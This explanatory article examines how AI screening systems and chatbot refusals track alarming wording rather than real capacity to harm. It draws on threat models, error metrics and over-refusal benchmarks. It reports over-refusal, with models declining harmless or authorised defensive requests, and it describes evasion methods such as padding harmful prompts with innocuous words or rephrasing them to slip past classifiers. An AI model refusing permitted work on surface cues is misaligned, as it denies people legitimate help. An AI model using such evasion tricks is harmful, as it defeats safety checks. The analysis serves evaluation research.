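# Signs of harmful intent and actual capacity to harm: how AI screening systems confuse them, and how capacity can be judged

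## What is the difference between intent, its visible signs and the capacity to harm?

Banks, social networks, AI companies and border agencies use automated systems, called screens here, to decide which people, messages, transactions or files to stop or review and which to let pass. Most screens are meant to catch people who intend harm, and they rely on visible signs such as wording, spending patterns or similarity to earlier cases. A person's capacity to do harm is separate from their intent, and visible signs can be a poor guide to it.

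Two invented cases show how a person's words can differ from their intent and capacity to harm. A student loses a video game and writes to a friend that he is going to burn down the developer's office with everyone in it. He does not mean it, lives on another continent and does not know the address. A maintenance contractor at a water utility politely asks a chatbot how long alarm logs usually keep their entries. She has keys to the plant, knows its control system and has decided to damage it. A screening system that judges messages by their wording will block the student's message and allow the contractor's question.

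Intent is a person's aim to cause harm. Screens do not observe intent, so they rely on a proxy, something visible used in place of the thing they are meant to detect. In the student's case, the proxy is a handful of violent words. A person's capacity to harm is the skill, means, access and opportunity to cause harm. Texts, computer files and genetic sequences also have a capacity, which is what they would enable if somebody used them. The capacity of a text can differ from that of the person who sends it. Many people could do harm with a working piece of attack software, while the contractor's question enables almost nothing by itself because all the capacity lies with her. A screen would therefore let her question pass even if it judged perfectly what each message would enable.

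Official definitions make a similar distinction. In a glossary for its risk analysts, the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS, 2010) defines intent as "a state of mind or desire to achieve an objective" and capability as the means to accomplish one. In DHS's usage, an adversary may have the intent without the capability, whereas a threat has both. But it is easy to confuse the state of mind with its visible signs, and DHS does so even in this glossary, where it illustrates the word "intent" with a sentence about the content of extremist websites.

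### Threat as a product

In 1958 the political scientist J. David Singer wrote the relation between the two as a formula:

perceived threat = estimated capability × estimated intent

Singer described how governments see rival states. *Rethinking Threat* (Vandepeer, 2011), a study of intelligence analysis in the United States, Britain and Australia, found that agencies already thought in these terms before Singer published and changed the model little in the following fifty years. Analysts used the formula to frame the question, and few ever did the multiplication.

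Because intent and capacity are multiplied rather than added, the result is near zero when either factor is near zero, so no amount of rage can make up for a complete lack of means. Made-up scores from 0 to 1 illustrate this. A screen that treats the student's threat as sincere might score his intent at 0.9, but with a capacity of 0.01 his threat comes to 0.009. The contractor, with 0.8 for intent and 0.9 for capacity, comes to 0.72. Her colleague on the day shift, who has the same keys and no grudge, might score 0.001 for intent and 0.9 for capacity, which comes to 0.0009, less than the student's score.

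Multiplying makes the most literal sense when the factors are probabilities. DHS splits the likelihood of a successful attack into the chance that somebody attempts it and the chance that the attempt succeeds. In its example, the chance of an attempt is 5%, the guards fail to stop it 10% of the time and the security equipment fails 30% of the time, so the chance of a successful attack is 0.05 × 0.1 × 0.3, or 0.15%. Success depends on both the attacker's skill and the target's defences, which is one reason people keep adding terms to Singer's formula. Vandepeer lists opportunity and vulnerability as the usual additions, and compares the result with the detective's "means, motive and opportunity", which police mostly apply after a crime to find out who did it. Williams (2009), in *Terrorist Threat Analysis*, proposed a different third factor, the adversary's authority to attack a specific target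 in a particular way.

A more serious criticism concerns the word "estimated". Governments could judge a rival state's capability by counting its weapons and soldiers, and its intent from what its leaders said in public and in private. Vandepeer argues that small groups and lone individuals offer no evidence as solid as this. Much of the equipment they would need is dual-use, with both legitimate and harmful uses. Small-scale production of chemical or biological weapons needs virtually the same equipment as making pesticides or brewing beer. The Provisional IRA began making bombs and mortars immediately before using them, so estimates of its stored weapons became a poor guide to what it could do. The money for the London bombings of July 2005 appears to have come from credit cards.

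Intent is no easier to estimate. One of the men later convicted over the failed London bombings of 21 July 2005 had come to police attention three times beforehand, but nobody had concluded that he was planning an attack. Another man carrying a bomb that day reportedly abandoned it in a bin, so even a correct estimate of his intent that morning would have been wrong by the afternoon. Sometimes a single discovery has to be used as evidence of both intent and capacity. When British police confirmed that a group had stored 600 kilograms of ammonium nitrate in a London storage unit, investigators treated it as evidence of both. That was reasonable, and it led to convictions, but an analyst who multiplies two estimates based on the same evidence counts that evidence twice.

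Al-Qaeda's interest in chemical weapons shows how much intent and its visible signs can differ from capacity. Osama bin Laden had called acquiring chemical and nuclear weapons a "religious duty", and analysts took this as the aim of the whole organisation. Before October 2001, they also received many reports that the group was producing such weapons. It became clear that al-Qaeda was far from having a true chemical weapons capability only when American forces got into its bases in Afghanistan.

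Vandepeer's main case studies cover three sets of successful attacks, in the United States, Bali and London, so they can show that estimates fail but not how often. His objection is also to the numbers being multiplied, not to the logic of multiplying them. It applies to capacity as much as to intent, so screens that judge capacity would face the problem of dual-use goods and hidden skills. Research on intent was also thin. The foreword to *From the Mind to the Feet* (Kuznar, Astorino-Courtois and Canna, 2011), a collection of essays for American defence and intelligence officials, describes near-universal agreement that intent is essential, but no coherent body of research designed to address it. Specialists in threat assessment, who judge whether a particular person is moving towards violence, can at least study that person, whereas a screen usually has only a message or a transaction.

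### When appearance and capacity disagree

A case can look alarming or ordinary, and either way the capacity to harm can be high or low. A screening system that uses alarming appearance as a proxy for capacity will predictably stop alarming cases with low capacity and pass ordinary-looking cases with high capacity.

A screen that follows only appearance wrongly flags a harmless case, a false positive, when the case looks alarming but the capacity to harm is low, as with the student. When the screen is a language model that declines to answer, researchers call this over-refusal. The screen misses a dangerous case when it looks ordinary but the capacity is high, as with the contractor. It is right to stop a capable bomb-maker who boasts about his bombs, but it would also stop a novelist, or a toxicologist who writes about lethal doses and has the means to poison someone but would never do it.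 It is also right to let through a question about roses from someone with no means of causing harm, at least until that person's capacity changes. When appearance and capacity agree, a screen that follows only appearance scores as well as one that follows capacity, so a test made up of such cases cannot show which of the two a screen follows.

In *Read the Scene, Not the Script*, Wu, Quan and colleagues (2025) built a test for language models in which each request has a background sentence, which sets how risky the request sounds, and a question, which sets how much harm an answer could do. The test has 600 requests in 150 groups of four, and each group pairs an alarming and a plain background with a harmful and a harmless question. The researchers call it an over-refusal when a model declines a harmless question in an alarming setting, and a "jailbreak" when it answers a harmful question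 in a plain one. Elsewhere, "jailbreak" usually means tricking a model past its safeguards.

The twelve models tested, all openly available and from 2024 and 2025, failed in opposite directions. Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct answered 18% of the harmful requests that sounded plain and refused 65% of the harmless ones that sounded alarming. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small Chinese reasoning model, answered 78% of the former and refused 5% of the latter. The design is open to dispute because the background sentence conveys the user's purpose as well as the tone. A model can therefore be marked as over-refusing when it declines a harmless question from someone who has just stated a bad aim, which some people would consider prudent.

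### Counting the errors

Suppose a screening system checks 100 messages and flags every one that looks alarming, and somebody later identifies the ten writers who both meant harm and could have done it.

| | Truly dangerous | Harmless | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looks alarming: flagged | 6 | 18 | 24 |
| Looks plain: let pass | 4 | 72 | 76 |
| All | 10 | 90 | 100 |

The base rate, the share of screened cases that are dangerous, is 10%. Recall, also called sensitivity, is the share of dangerous cases that the screen flags, 6 of 10, or 60%. The false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags, 18 of 90, or 20%. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are dangerous, 6 of 24, or 25%, so three out of four flagged cases are harmless. That proportion rises as real threats get rarer. Accuracy is misleading here because a screen that flagged nothing would be right about 90 of the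 100 messages, while this one is right about 78.

Youden's J, which is recall minus the false positive rate, avoids that problem. Here it is 0.60 − 0.20 = 0.40. A value of 1 means perfect discrimination, 0 means the screen flags dangerous and harmless cases at the same rate, and a negative value means it flags harmless cases at a higher rate than dangerous ones. Because J uses only rates within each column, it stays the same when the base rate changes.

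*Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from Meta in which two classifiers rank differently depending on the measure used. Both looked for safety violations among 1,000 samples, 8.3% of which were violations. The first caught 76% of the violations and wrongly flagged about 15% of the other samples. The second caught 57% and wrongly flagged about 8%. The second had higher accuracy, at 90% to 85%, but the first had a higher J (the share of violations caught minus the share of other samples wrongly flagged), at 0.61 to 0.49.

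Collot and colleagues wanted a measure for comparing how often different AI models misbehave, and J suits that purpose, but it is not enough for someone screening people. J gives one percentage point of recall the same weight as one percentage point of false positives, but in the table above, a point in the harmless column represents nine times as many people as a point in the dangerous column. How many harmless people one may stop in order to catch a dangerous one depends on how bad each kind of mistake is, and cannot be decided from J alone.

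A respectable J also doesn't show that a screen has assessed capacity. The screen in the table reaches 0.40 on wording alone, because alarming words and real danger tend to occur together in those 100 messages. They don't in Wu and colleagues' test, where the same rule would flag half the harmful requests and half the harmless ones, for a J of 0. On the mismatched requests alone, where harmful requests sound plain and harmless ones sound alarming, it would get every one wrong and score −1. The error rates Wu and colleagues report give their twelve models a J between about 0.08 and 0.42 on those mismatched requests. These scores are poor, but all are above zero because each model refused the harmful requests more often than the harmless ones. Wu and colleagues' term for the models' fault, "consequence-blindness", is therefore too strong for what they measured.

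All these figures depend on the column headings being accurate. If the people who labelled the 100 messages had gone by how threatening each one sounded, the screen would score very well, but the score would measure how well it detects a threatening tone. Psychologists met this problem early, with traits such as personality that nobody can verify directly. They call the issue construct validity, which *Measuring what Matters* (2025) defines as whether a test measures what it is meant to measure. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) describes two ways a measure can fall short, and both apply to screens. It may cover only part of the concept, as when a threat detector analyses words but not access. Or something irrelevant, such as slang or a taste for dark jokes, may affect the score.

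One way to check what a test measures is to see whether it agrees with other tests that share its label. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) compared the results of 53 language models on 56 benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. Among benchmarks meant to measure refusal, or the detection of unsafe content, the rankings of the models were often only weakly related, and some ran in opposite directions. The format of a test predicted agreement better than its subject did. The researchers warn that safety concepts may have several dimensions, in which case weak agreement need not mean a bad test. That explains less well why models that did better at refusing harmful requests tended to do worse at answering harmless ones. One would expect this pattern if models differ mainly in how readily they refuse, and much less in how well they tell the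 two kinds of request apart.

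## Why do screening systems learn the signs instead of the capacity?

Most screening systems now learn from past cases. Developers collect messages, files or transactions, label each "harmful" or "safe", for example, and train a classifier, a program that predicts the labels of new cases. Training adjusts the classifier until its predictions match the labels. Capacity to harm influences the result only if the labels reflect it and no easier clue predicts the labels equally well.

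### Labels record opinions

Reviewers who label messages usually see only the messages. They can tell that the student's threat in the earlier example sounds violent, but not that he lives on another continent. Their labels record what they thought of the text, so a classifier that predicted every label correctly would still be predicting reviewers' opinions. Those opinions may be biased, for instance against a dialect. Official findings of fraud are also used as labels, and they are sometimes wrong.

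Developers can also mistakenly ask reviewers a factual question, such as whether a message mentions a weapon, when the system will have to judge whether to stop the message. Most organisations don't publish how they label their data, but *Judging facts, judging norms* identified a few that had used factual labels for systems meant to make judgments.

In computer security, the opinions used as training labels often come from other programs. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (Arp, Quiring and colleagues, 2020) reports that reliable labels for malicious software are rarely available, so researchers commonly take them from VirusTotal, a service that runs files through many antivirus scanners and does not always give consistent results. In the paper's own experiments, every app labelled malicious had been detected by at least ten scanners. A classifier trained on such labels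 learns what scanners flag, which may differ from what can do damage.

They also found labels that no longer matched the data. VulDeePecker, a neural network that looks for security flaws in source code, learned from examples of buffer overflows, in which a program writes more data into a block of memory than the block can hold. Its designers cut each code sample to 50 words and symbols and replaced the numbers with placeholders. This could remove the size of the block and the length of the data, which are both needed to tell whether an overflow is possible, but the sample kept its label. More broadly, *Top Score on the Wrong Exam* (2024) argues that deciding whether a function is vulnerable may require seeing the code around it. Classifiers that see only the function still score well, even a simple one given only word counts.

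More data will not necessarily help if the label is wrong. If reviewers are too suspicious of people from one region, for example, data on where people live will help a risk algorithm reproduce that suspicion. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* describes a widespread view that an algorithm should receive all the available data because it will discard whatever is useless, which is reasonable if the label is right.

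Language models now do some of the labelling, but a model that reads only the message has no more information about the sender's means than a human reviewer of the same message. *Chasing Shadows* (Evertz, Risse and colleagues, 2025) lists inaccurate model-written labels as one of nine common faults in security research that uses language models. It reviews 72 papers from 2023 and 2024 and finds at least one of the nine faults in every paper, though it finds the labelling fault in no more than a fifth of them.

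### Any clue that predicts the label will do

Even when the labels are accurate, a classifier can rely on anything that happens to occur alongside them. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines a shortcut as a rule that works on new cases resembling the training data but fails when conditions change. In one example, a small neural network learned to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. The stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were in the other two corners. The network did well on new pictures with the same layout, but when the researchers moved the shapes around, it did no better than guessing. It had learned position instead of shape, and the training pictures did not show which of the two its designers wanted.

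A larger collection of pictures often contains the same shortcuts, because many shortcuts reflect real regularities. Cows usually stand on grass, so a classifier can score well on photographs of cows by recognising grass. Similarly, some people who plan violence write violently.

Arp and colleagues measured the effect of a shortcut on detectors of malicious Android apps by training two types of classifier on 10,000 harmless apps from Google's store and 1,000 malicious apps from Chinese stores. The better one, DREBIN, caught 96% of the malicious apps. When the malicious apps also came from Google's store, it caught 85%, though its overall accuracy fell only from 99.4% to 98.0%. One of the five strongest signs of a harmless app had been the web address of Google's store. DREBIN had partly learned where apps came from, but it still caught most of the malicious ones without that clue.

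VulDeePecker relied heavily on brackets, commas and the placeholders for numbers. A much simpler classifier, which looked at fragments of three symbols, found 96% of the flaws, compared with VulDeePecker's 82% at the same false positive rate. Arp and colleagues also reviewed 30 papers from leading security conferences and found shortcuts of this kind in a fifth of them. They could not tell whether some of the others had the same problem, because the researchers had not tried to explain their classifiers' decisions. Malware classifiers can also learn to recognise packing, a compression method that harmless software uses too.

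More recent work on language models has found the same fault. *False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tested probes, which are small classifiers that use a language model's internal activity to decide whether a request is malicious. The probes were more than 98% accurate on requests from the collections used in training, but a simple method that counted words and word pairs did nearly as well. On malicious requests from other collections, the probes caught between 0% and 43%.

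The researchers then replaced the harmful content of the malicious requests but kept the sentence structure, so that a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. The probes still flagged between 63% and 92% of these harmless requests. When a language model rephrased the harmless requests, the probes correctly classified 83% to 100% of them as harmless, which suggests they had been responding largely to sentence structure. The training data was partly responsible, because its malicious requests differed from its ordinary instructions and questions in form as well as purpose.

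*The Illusion of Intent*, a 2026 conference paper, reports an even larger drop. It measures how often a probe scores a malicious prompt above a harmless one, where 1.0 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. After the researchers removed the most telling words, the figure fell from 1.0 to below 0.10. That is far worse than guessing, so the remaining clues must have led the probe to score harmless prompts higher. In a small pilot study, training on pairs of malicious and harmless prompts with the same vocabulary made the probes substantially more robust.

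Models can also learn shortcuts based on where text appears in a prompt. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in text that a language model will read, such as a web page. To teach models to resist these attacks, developers train them on examples in which the attack often comes late in the prompt. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, gave defended models prompts made of two unrelated, harmless exam questions. On a test of general knowledge, a Llama 3 model with a defence called StruQ refused 6% of the first questions and 90% of the second ones. Without the defence, it refused 0.5% and 4%. With another defence, SecAlign, the rates were 3.5% and 34%.

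Adding a single word common in attacks, such as "override", also raised wrongful refusals by up to 50%, while adding a neutral technical term of similar length did not. *The Autonomy Tax* (2026) found that StruQ refused about 70% of harmless samples containing such words, including documentation on how to ignore whitespace when comparing two files. Another defence had been trained on harmless security documents labelled as safe, to prevent this kind of error. It accepted instructions to override a timeout setting but refused guidance on bypassing a certificate check during software development. After the extra training, it relied on a narrower shortcut, refusing text that combined a trigger word with security vocabulary.

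Some screens do not react this way. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) tested several on harmless prompts containing words typical of attacks. Granite wrongly flagged 10.6% of the prompts with three such words and Qwen3Guard flagged 3.5%, while LLaDA-Guard and ShieldGemma flagged none. A screen can also avoid false positives by flagging very little, which may partly explain ShieldGemma's result. In *Shortcut Learning in Safety* (2025), Tasawong, Laosaengpha and colleagues compared six screens for language models on six tests, and a version of ShieldGemma had the lowest average recall, at 66%. In an example of the same weakness from *Safety-Flag* (2026), a model with few false alarms let through a statement that disabled children should not be allowed in public schools. LLaDA-Guard is better evidence that developers can avoid the fault, because it also performed strongly on tests that included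 harmful prompts.

Removing a shortcut can make a screening system miss more harmful prompts. Tasawong and colleagues shuffled the words of each prompt, which destroys most of the meaning but keeps the vocabulary, and measured how strongly the screening system WildGuard still reacted. They then subtracted this reaction from its original score. With the full effect of harm-related words removed, average precision rose from 69% to 75%, but recall fell from 94% to 86%. The words had been misleading in some cases and informative in others, and removing their effect did not make WildGuard better at interpreting the rest of the prompt.

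### Outcomes are missing for many cases

Developers could label each case by whether harm followed instead of by reviewers' opinions, but earlier decisions determine which outcomes anyone sees. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) uses bail as an example. A court learns whether a defendant would miss a hearing only if the judge releases them, and judges do not release people at random.

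D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, recalls the same difficulty from advising a company that made small loans. When the AI system would have refused an applicant whom a loan officer had accepted, he could look up whether the borrower had repaid. When it would have accepted an applicant whom the officer had refused, there was no loan to look up. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 applicants were refused by the officers but would have been accepted by the AI system. If all 100 would have defaulted, the AI system made 100 more mistakes on them than the officers did, and if all would have repaid, it made 100 fewer. The difference between the two could therefore lie anywhere in a range of 200 mistakes, and adding a million applicants with the same pattern of decisions would not shrink that range as a proportion of all applicants.

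Lakkaraju and colleagues partly solve the problem by comparing judges. They start with the defendants released by a lenient judge, whose outcomes they know, and let an algorithm detain the riskiest until its release rate matches that of a stricter judge. They can then compare how many of the remaining defendants failed to return with how many of the stricter judge's did. The method cannot assess an algorithm that would release more people than the most lenient judge. Newer methods, which D'Amour explains, combine data from two groups of decisions in a randomised trial. They narrow the range of possible results but cannot reduce it to a single number without further assumptions.

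A lender eventually learns what happened to each loan it made, but when a platform's screen for harmful intent lets a message pass, the platform usually learns nothing about what the sender did next. It learns most about the messages it flags, because people investigate those. Reviewers would look into the student's threat but never see the contractor's question. If developers then retrained the screen on the reviewed cases, the new data would include no dangerous people who wrote plainly, and a test on the same data would not reveal that the screen misses them.

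Statistical corrections assume that the data include at least a few cases of every kind. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) notes that this assumption is rarely reasonable, since people whom every expert would turn away never enter the data. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) still needs a version of the assumption to obtain exact estimates. A platform could investigate a random sample of the messages it passes, but if one user in 100,000 is dangerous, it would have to investigate messages from about 100,000 users, on average, to find one who is.

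### People who mean harm can drop the signs

Someone who wants to get past a screen has a reason to learn what it flags, while a harmless user usually doesn't and goes on joking or writing about poisons as before. In the earlier table of 100 messages, the screen flagged six of the ten dangerous writers. If three of those six learn to avoid what it flags, recall drops from 60% to 30% while the false positive rate stays at 20%. Youden's J falls from 0.40 to 0.10, and precision from 25% to 14%.

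Changing the signs can take very little skill. Tasawong and colleagues added words common in safe prompts, such as "What", "How" and "can", to the end of 683 harmful prompts without forming sentences. More of the harmful prompts passed as they added more words, up to 135 for a screen called NemoGuard but only 20 for another called WildGuard. The researchers were testing a weakness, so their result shows what an attacker could do but not how many attackers do it.

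Arp and colleagues recommend that designers assume an opponent who studies the screen and adapts to it. More than half of the 30 papers they reviewed did not fully account for such opponents. Screens that look for unusual behaviour are also vulnerable, because an attacker can introduce illegitimate activity gradually until it counts as normal.

Some offenders are careless or want attention, and a screen that catches only them may still be worth running. Offenders also find it harder to avoid signs that are part of how they would do the harm than to change their words. The contractor can easily rephrase her question, but she cannot damage the plant from inside without getting in.

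### When dangerous people are rare

If dangerous people are rare enough, most of the people flagged by even a very accurate screen will be harmless. Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, imagined a small computer network that produces a million log records a day and suffers two intrusions, each affecting ten records, so that one record in 50,000 belongs to an intrusion. If a detector caught every intrusion but had a false positive rate of 1 in 1,000, only about 2% of its alarms would be genuine. For two thirds to be genuine, the rate would have to be about 1 in 100,000. Drawing on research on industrial plants, Axelsson suggested that most operators lose faith in an alarm by the time half of its warnings are false. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* says that when few of a network's users are hackers, acting on every alarm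 is expensive, but ignoring the alarms makes the system useless.

The numbers are more extreme on a large platform. Suppose 100 of 10 million users are dangerous, and a screen has a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 0.1%, which gives it a J of almost 0.9. A second check assesses flagged users' capacity to harm, and keeps 80% of the true flags and 2% of the false ones.

| | Dangerous users flagged | Harmless users flagged | Precision | Dangerous users missed |
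|---|---|---|---|---|
| After the first screen | 90 | about 10,000 | 0.9% | 10 |
| After the capacity check | 72 | about 200 | about 26% | 28 |

The second check removes 98% of the false flags, but it also wrongly clears 18 dangerous users whom the first screen had flagged, and it cannot catch the ten whom the first screen missed.

One can get the same precision from odds. The odds that a random user is dangerous are 1 to 99,999. Each check multiplies the odds for the users it flags by its recall divided by its false positive rate:

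(1 / 99,999) × (0.9 / 0.001) × (0.8 / 0.02) ≈ 0.36

Odds of 0.36 to 1 correspond to a probability of about 26%.

Multiplying in this way assumes that the checks are independent within each group. Among dangerous users, and separately among harmless ones, the second check must be equally likely to keep a user whether or not the first screen flagged that user. This assumption fails if both checks depend on wording, because the 10,000 harmless users who were flagged all wrote something that sounds alarming. If the second check kept 20% of them instead of 2%, 2,000 harmless users would remain and precision would be about 3.5%. The assumption also fails if dangerous people who write openly tend to be less capable than those who don't. If the second check kept only half of the 90 dangerous users who were flagged, the two stages together would miss 55 of the 100 dangerous users.

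The 2% figure also depends on the kind of harm. Few people who rant about a water plant have keys to it, but nearly everyone who threatens to stab a neighbour owns a kitchen knife. Checking whether people have the means would therefore remove almost none of the false flags for stabbing threats.

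## Do language models refuse requests because of how they sound?

A chatbot that refuses a request is screening its user. A model trained to refuse harmful requests can learn the same kinds of shortcut as other classifiers, so it may refuse a harmless question that contains an alarming word. To measure how often this happens, researchers first have to establish which part of the system refused.

### Where refusals come from

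A refusal can arise at three points. The provider may run a classifier that blocks the request before or while the model answers. The model may write a refusal. An output filter may withhold an answer the model has already written. A test that only counts unanswered requests does not distinguish between these.

In *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, Jordan (2026) used the status information that providers return with each reply to distinguish prompts blocked by a classifier from those the model refused. As groundwork for a study of persuasion, Jordan sent 7,664 prompts from ten public tests to six models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Anthropic's Opus 5 left about a fifth of them unanswered. An input classifier blocked 794 prompts, and the model refused another 790. Of the 794 blocked prompts, 517 were labelled harmless in the tests.

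Classifiers played a much smaller part for the other models. They blocked 146 prompts to GPT-5.6 Sol, 38 and 19 to two Gemini models, and none to the smaller Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5 mini. Output filters withheld only four answers across all six models. Studying Opus 5's inner workings could therefore explain only about half of its refusals, and retraining it would not remove the rest.

Refusals are also easy to miscount. Many researchers count them by searching replies for phrases such as "I'm sorry, but I can't". With this method, Jordan found a refusal rate of 32.8% for GPT-5 mini, but the rate was 20.9% when two other language models judged the replies. The phrase search counted too many because GPT-5 mini often opens with a refusal phrase and then answers the question. Opus 5 tends to refuse more conversationally, so the search missed many of its refusals and gave 7.0% instead of 11.5%.

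### Tests of over-refusal

An early test of over-refusal, *XSTest* (2023), contains harmless prompts that superficially resemble unsafe ones, such as a question about Harry Potter's criminal history. Several leading models of the time refused many of them. One setup of Meta's Llama 2 called questions about how to blow up a balloon or hammer in a tack "not meaningful" and did not answer. *XSTest* attributes such errors to "lexical overfitting", meaning the models were too sensitive to certain words and phrases.

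*OR-Bench* (2024) introduced an automated way to produce large numbers of prompts that sound harmful but are safe to answer. It counts a reply as over-refusal if the model declines to help when a safe and plausible answer is possible. Under this definition, a model should answer a shopkeeper who asks which shoplifting methods to look out for. A shoplifter posing as a shopkeeper could ask the same question, but a list of common methods would add little to what a thief can already do. To apply the definition, someone therefore has to judge what an answer would enable.

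Current models now rarely fail the older tests. In Jordan's figures, which count only refusals written by the model, the six models refused between 0.4% and 2.8% of XSTest's harmless prompts. Crude mistakes about balloons and tacks seem to have mostly disappeared, although developers have had access to these prompts for three years and may have trained on them. On the harder part of OR-Bench, refusal rates still range from 6.2% for Opus 5 to 32.8% for Haiku 4.5, and Opus 5's input classifier blocked a further 17.4% of those prompts.

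On FalseReject, a newer collection of harmless prompts, the models refused between 15.2% and 45.2%. *Health-ORSC-Bench*, which has 31,920 harmless prompts about health, reports that models tuned for safety often refused up to 80% of its "Hard" ones. These tests concentrate on prompts near the boundary of what models will answer, so they do not show how often models refuse ordinary users. The "harmless" labels are also more open to dispute there, and some of the refusals may be reasonable.

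### Requests from network defenders

People who defend computer networks have to discuss attacks, so their requests often sound like those of attackers. In *Defensive Refusal Bias*, Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026) studied how three models from 2024 handled 2,390 requests from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, where student teams protect live systems against professional attackers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5% of requests, GPT-4o 10.2% and Llama 3.3 70B 6.6%, for an overall rate of 12.2%. The researchers treated every refusal as a mistake because the students had permission for what they were doing.

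The models refused 30.5% of requests that contained at least one of eleven attack-related terms, such as "exploit", "payload" or "bypass", and 11.2% of requests that contained none. Refusals were most common for securing system settings (43.8%) and analysing malicious software (34.3%), both of which matter a great deal to defenders. The models refused no requests to analyse logs, a task that requires less attack vocabulary.

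The comparison was not randomised. Students chose their own words, and those who mentioned a payload may also have asked for something riskier. Campbell and colleagues describe the two groups of requests as equivalent in meaning, but they sorted them by keyword and did not match them.

The researchers also detected refusals by matching phrases. Their list included "potentially malicious" and "could be used for", which a helpful answer about malware might well contain. In a check of 200 replies, the detector counted 50% as refusals, but three of the researchers read the same replies and counted 35%. The reported refusal rates are therefore probably too high. The gap between the two groups may also be too large, if such phrases are more common in answers about attacks.

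The model refused 21.8% of requests that mentioned the competition or claimed authorisation, compared with 11.6% of the rest. The highest refusal rate in the study, 50%, was for requests that combined a claim of authorisation with an offensive term, but the published percentages imply there were only about ten of these.

Campbell and colleagues then used a language model to remove the statements from refused requests, and the refusal rate in that group fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. This is better evidence than the first comparison because the tasks stayed largely the same. But models' responses vary between attempts, so some refused requests would probably have succeeded on a second try without any change, and the study reports no control for this.

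Attackers also claim to be security researchers, and the models may have learned to associate such claims with deception. It is reasonable for a model to ignore the claim, since anyone can type it, but the claim should count against a user only if attackers make it more often than defenders do. Under verified access, the provider would check the user's role, so the model would not have to rely on the claim.

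Single words explain few of the refusals. The published percentages imply that only about 118 of the 2,390 requests contained any of the eleven terms, and that nearly nine in ten refusals were of requests with none of them. Campbell and colleagues also trained classifiers to predict which requests the models had refused. They measured each classifier by its AUC, which is how often it scored a refused request above an answered one. Guessing gives 0.5. A classifier given only the offensive terms and the statements of authorisation reached 0.572, while one that used embeddings, lists of numbers that are similar for texts with similar meanings, reached 0.827.

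Refused requests also tended to resemble each other. Of the ten requests closest in meaning to a refused request, 32.7% had also been refused, compared with 12.3% of the ten closest to an answered request. This suggests that the models used closeness in meaning as a proxy more than individual words. Campbell and colleagues attribute the refusals to closeness in meaning to harmful content, but they measured closeness to other refused requests and had no attackers' requests for comparison. Embeddings also capture topic and style, so the result does not show exactly what the models were reacting to. Without attackers' requests, the study can estimate a false positive rate but not recall, and therefore not Youden's J.

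### Why refusal rates can mislead

*RefusalBench*, a biology test from the company Applied Scientific, includes requests that a model should answer and requests that it arguably should not. Its 141 prompts about protein research form 47 sets of three. Each set keeps the task the same but changes the biological target, so that one prompt is harmless, one borderline and one dual-use. Each model receives every prompt five times. The first round, in May 2026, covered 19 models, and the leaderboard has since grown to 22.

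The leaderboard's J is the refusal rate on a separate set of clearly dangerous prompts minus the rate on the harmless prompts. The last column below uses the dual-use prompts instead.

| Model | Harmless prompts refused | Dual-use prompts refused | Refused across all three levels | J with clearly dangerous prompts | J with dual-use prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 91% | 95% | 95% | 0.09 | 0.04 |
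| Claude Opus 4.7 | 77% | 100% | 91% | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 33% | 100% | 75% | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Grok 4.20 | 3% | 82% | 46% | 0.97 | 0.79 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4% | 17% | 8% | 0.92 | 0.13 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.01 | 0.00 |

Kimi K2.6 refused most often, but it refused harmless prompts almost as often as dangerous ones, so its refusals are a poor guide to a request's risk. Grok 4.20 refused about half as often and had the highest J on both measures. More refusals can also make a screen worse, as happened with Anthropic's models. Opus 4.5 already refused every dual-use prompt, so when Opus 4.7 refused more prompts overall, the increase came from harmless and borderline ones, and J fell from 0.67 to 0.23. J rose to 0.43 with Opus 4.8.

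Among these six models, the two versions of J differ most for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which refused nearly all the clearly dangerous prompts but few of the dual-use ones. Refusing so few dual-use prompts is a fault only if models should refuse such requests at all, and by definition these have legitimate uses. The refusal rates also don't measure how much a partial answer would help someone, which requires separately assessing whether the answer is usable.

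Because the task stays the same within each set, any difference in refusals between harmless and dual-use prompts must come from the target. A general tendency to refuse technical or alarming language would therefore not easily explain Grok's refusal rates of 3% and 82%. But the name of a dangerous organism is also a visible sign, and a simple filter with a list of such names could do well on these sets without assessing what an answer would enable. Opus 4.7's refusal of 77% of the harmless prompts must have another cause, perhaps the type of task.

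### Do models judge wording instead of consequences?

Wu and colleagues tested models by pairing alarming and plain backgrounds with harmful and harmless questions, and they offer a general explanation for such errors. Safety training usually rewards a model for the right decision about a request without showing it what would follow from an answer. They argue that models therefore learn to judge wording instead of consequences. In one of their examples, a model refuses to explain how to kill a Python process, which only means stopping a program.

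If language models refuse requests because of how they sound, telling a model to consider consequences should help it refuse harmful requests that sound harmless. Researchers tested this on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. With no extra instruction, it complied with 73% of harmful requests that had been reworded to sound acceptable. A general instruction about safety reduced this to 35%, and an instruction to consider consequences reduced it to 27%. The two instructions worked about equally well against two other kinds of attack, which add meaningless text or a special opening to the request.

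The model complied with 66% of XSTest prompts when given no instruction, 50% when told to consider consequences and 46% when given the general safety instruction. Both instructions made the model more overcautious, the safety instruction more so.

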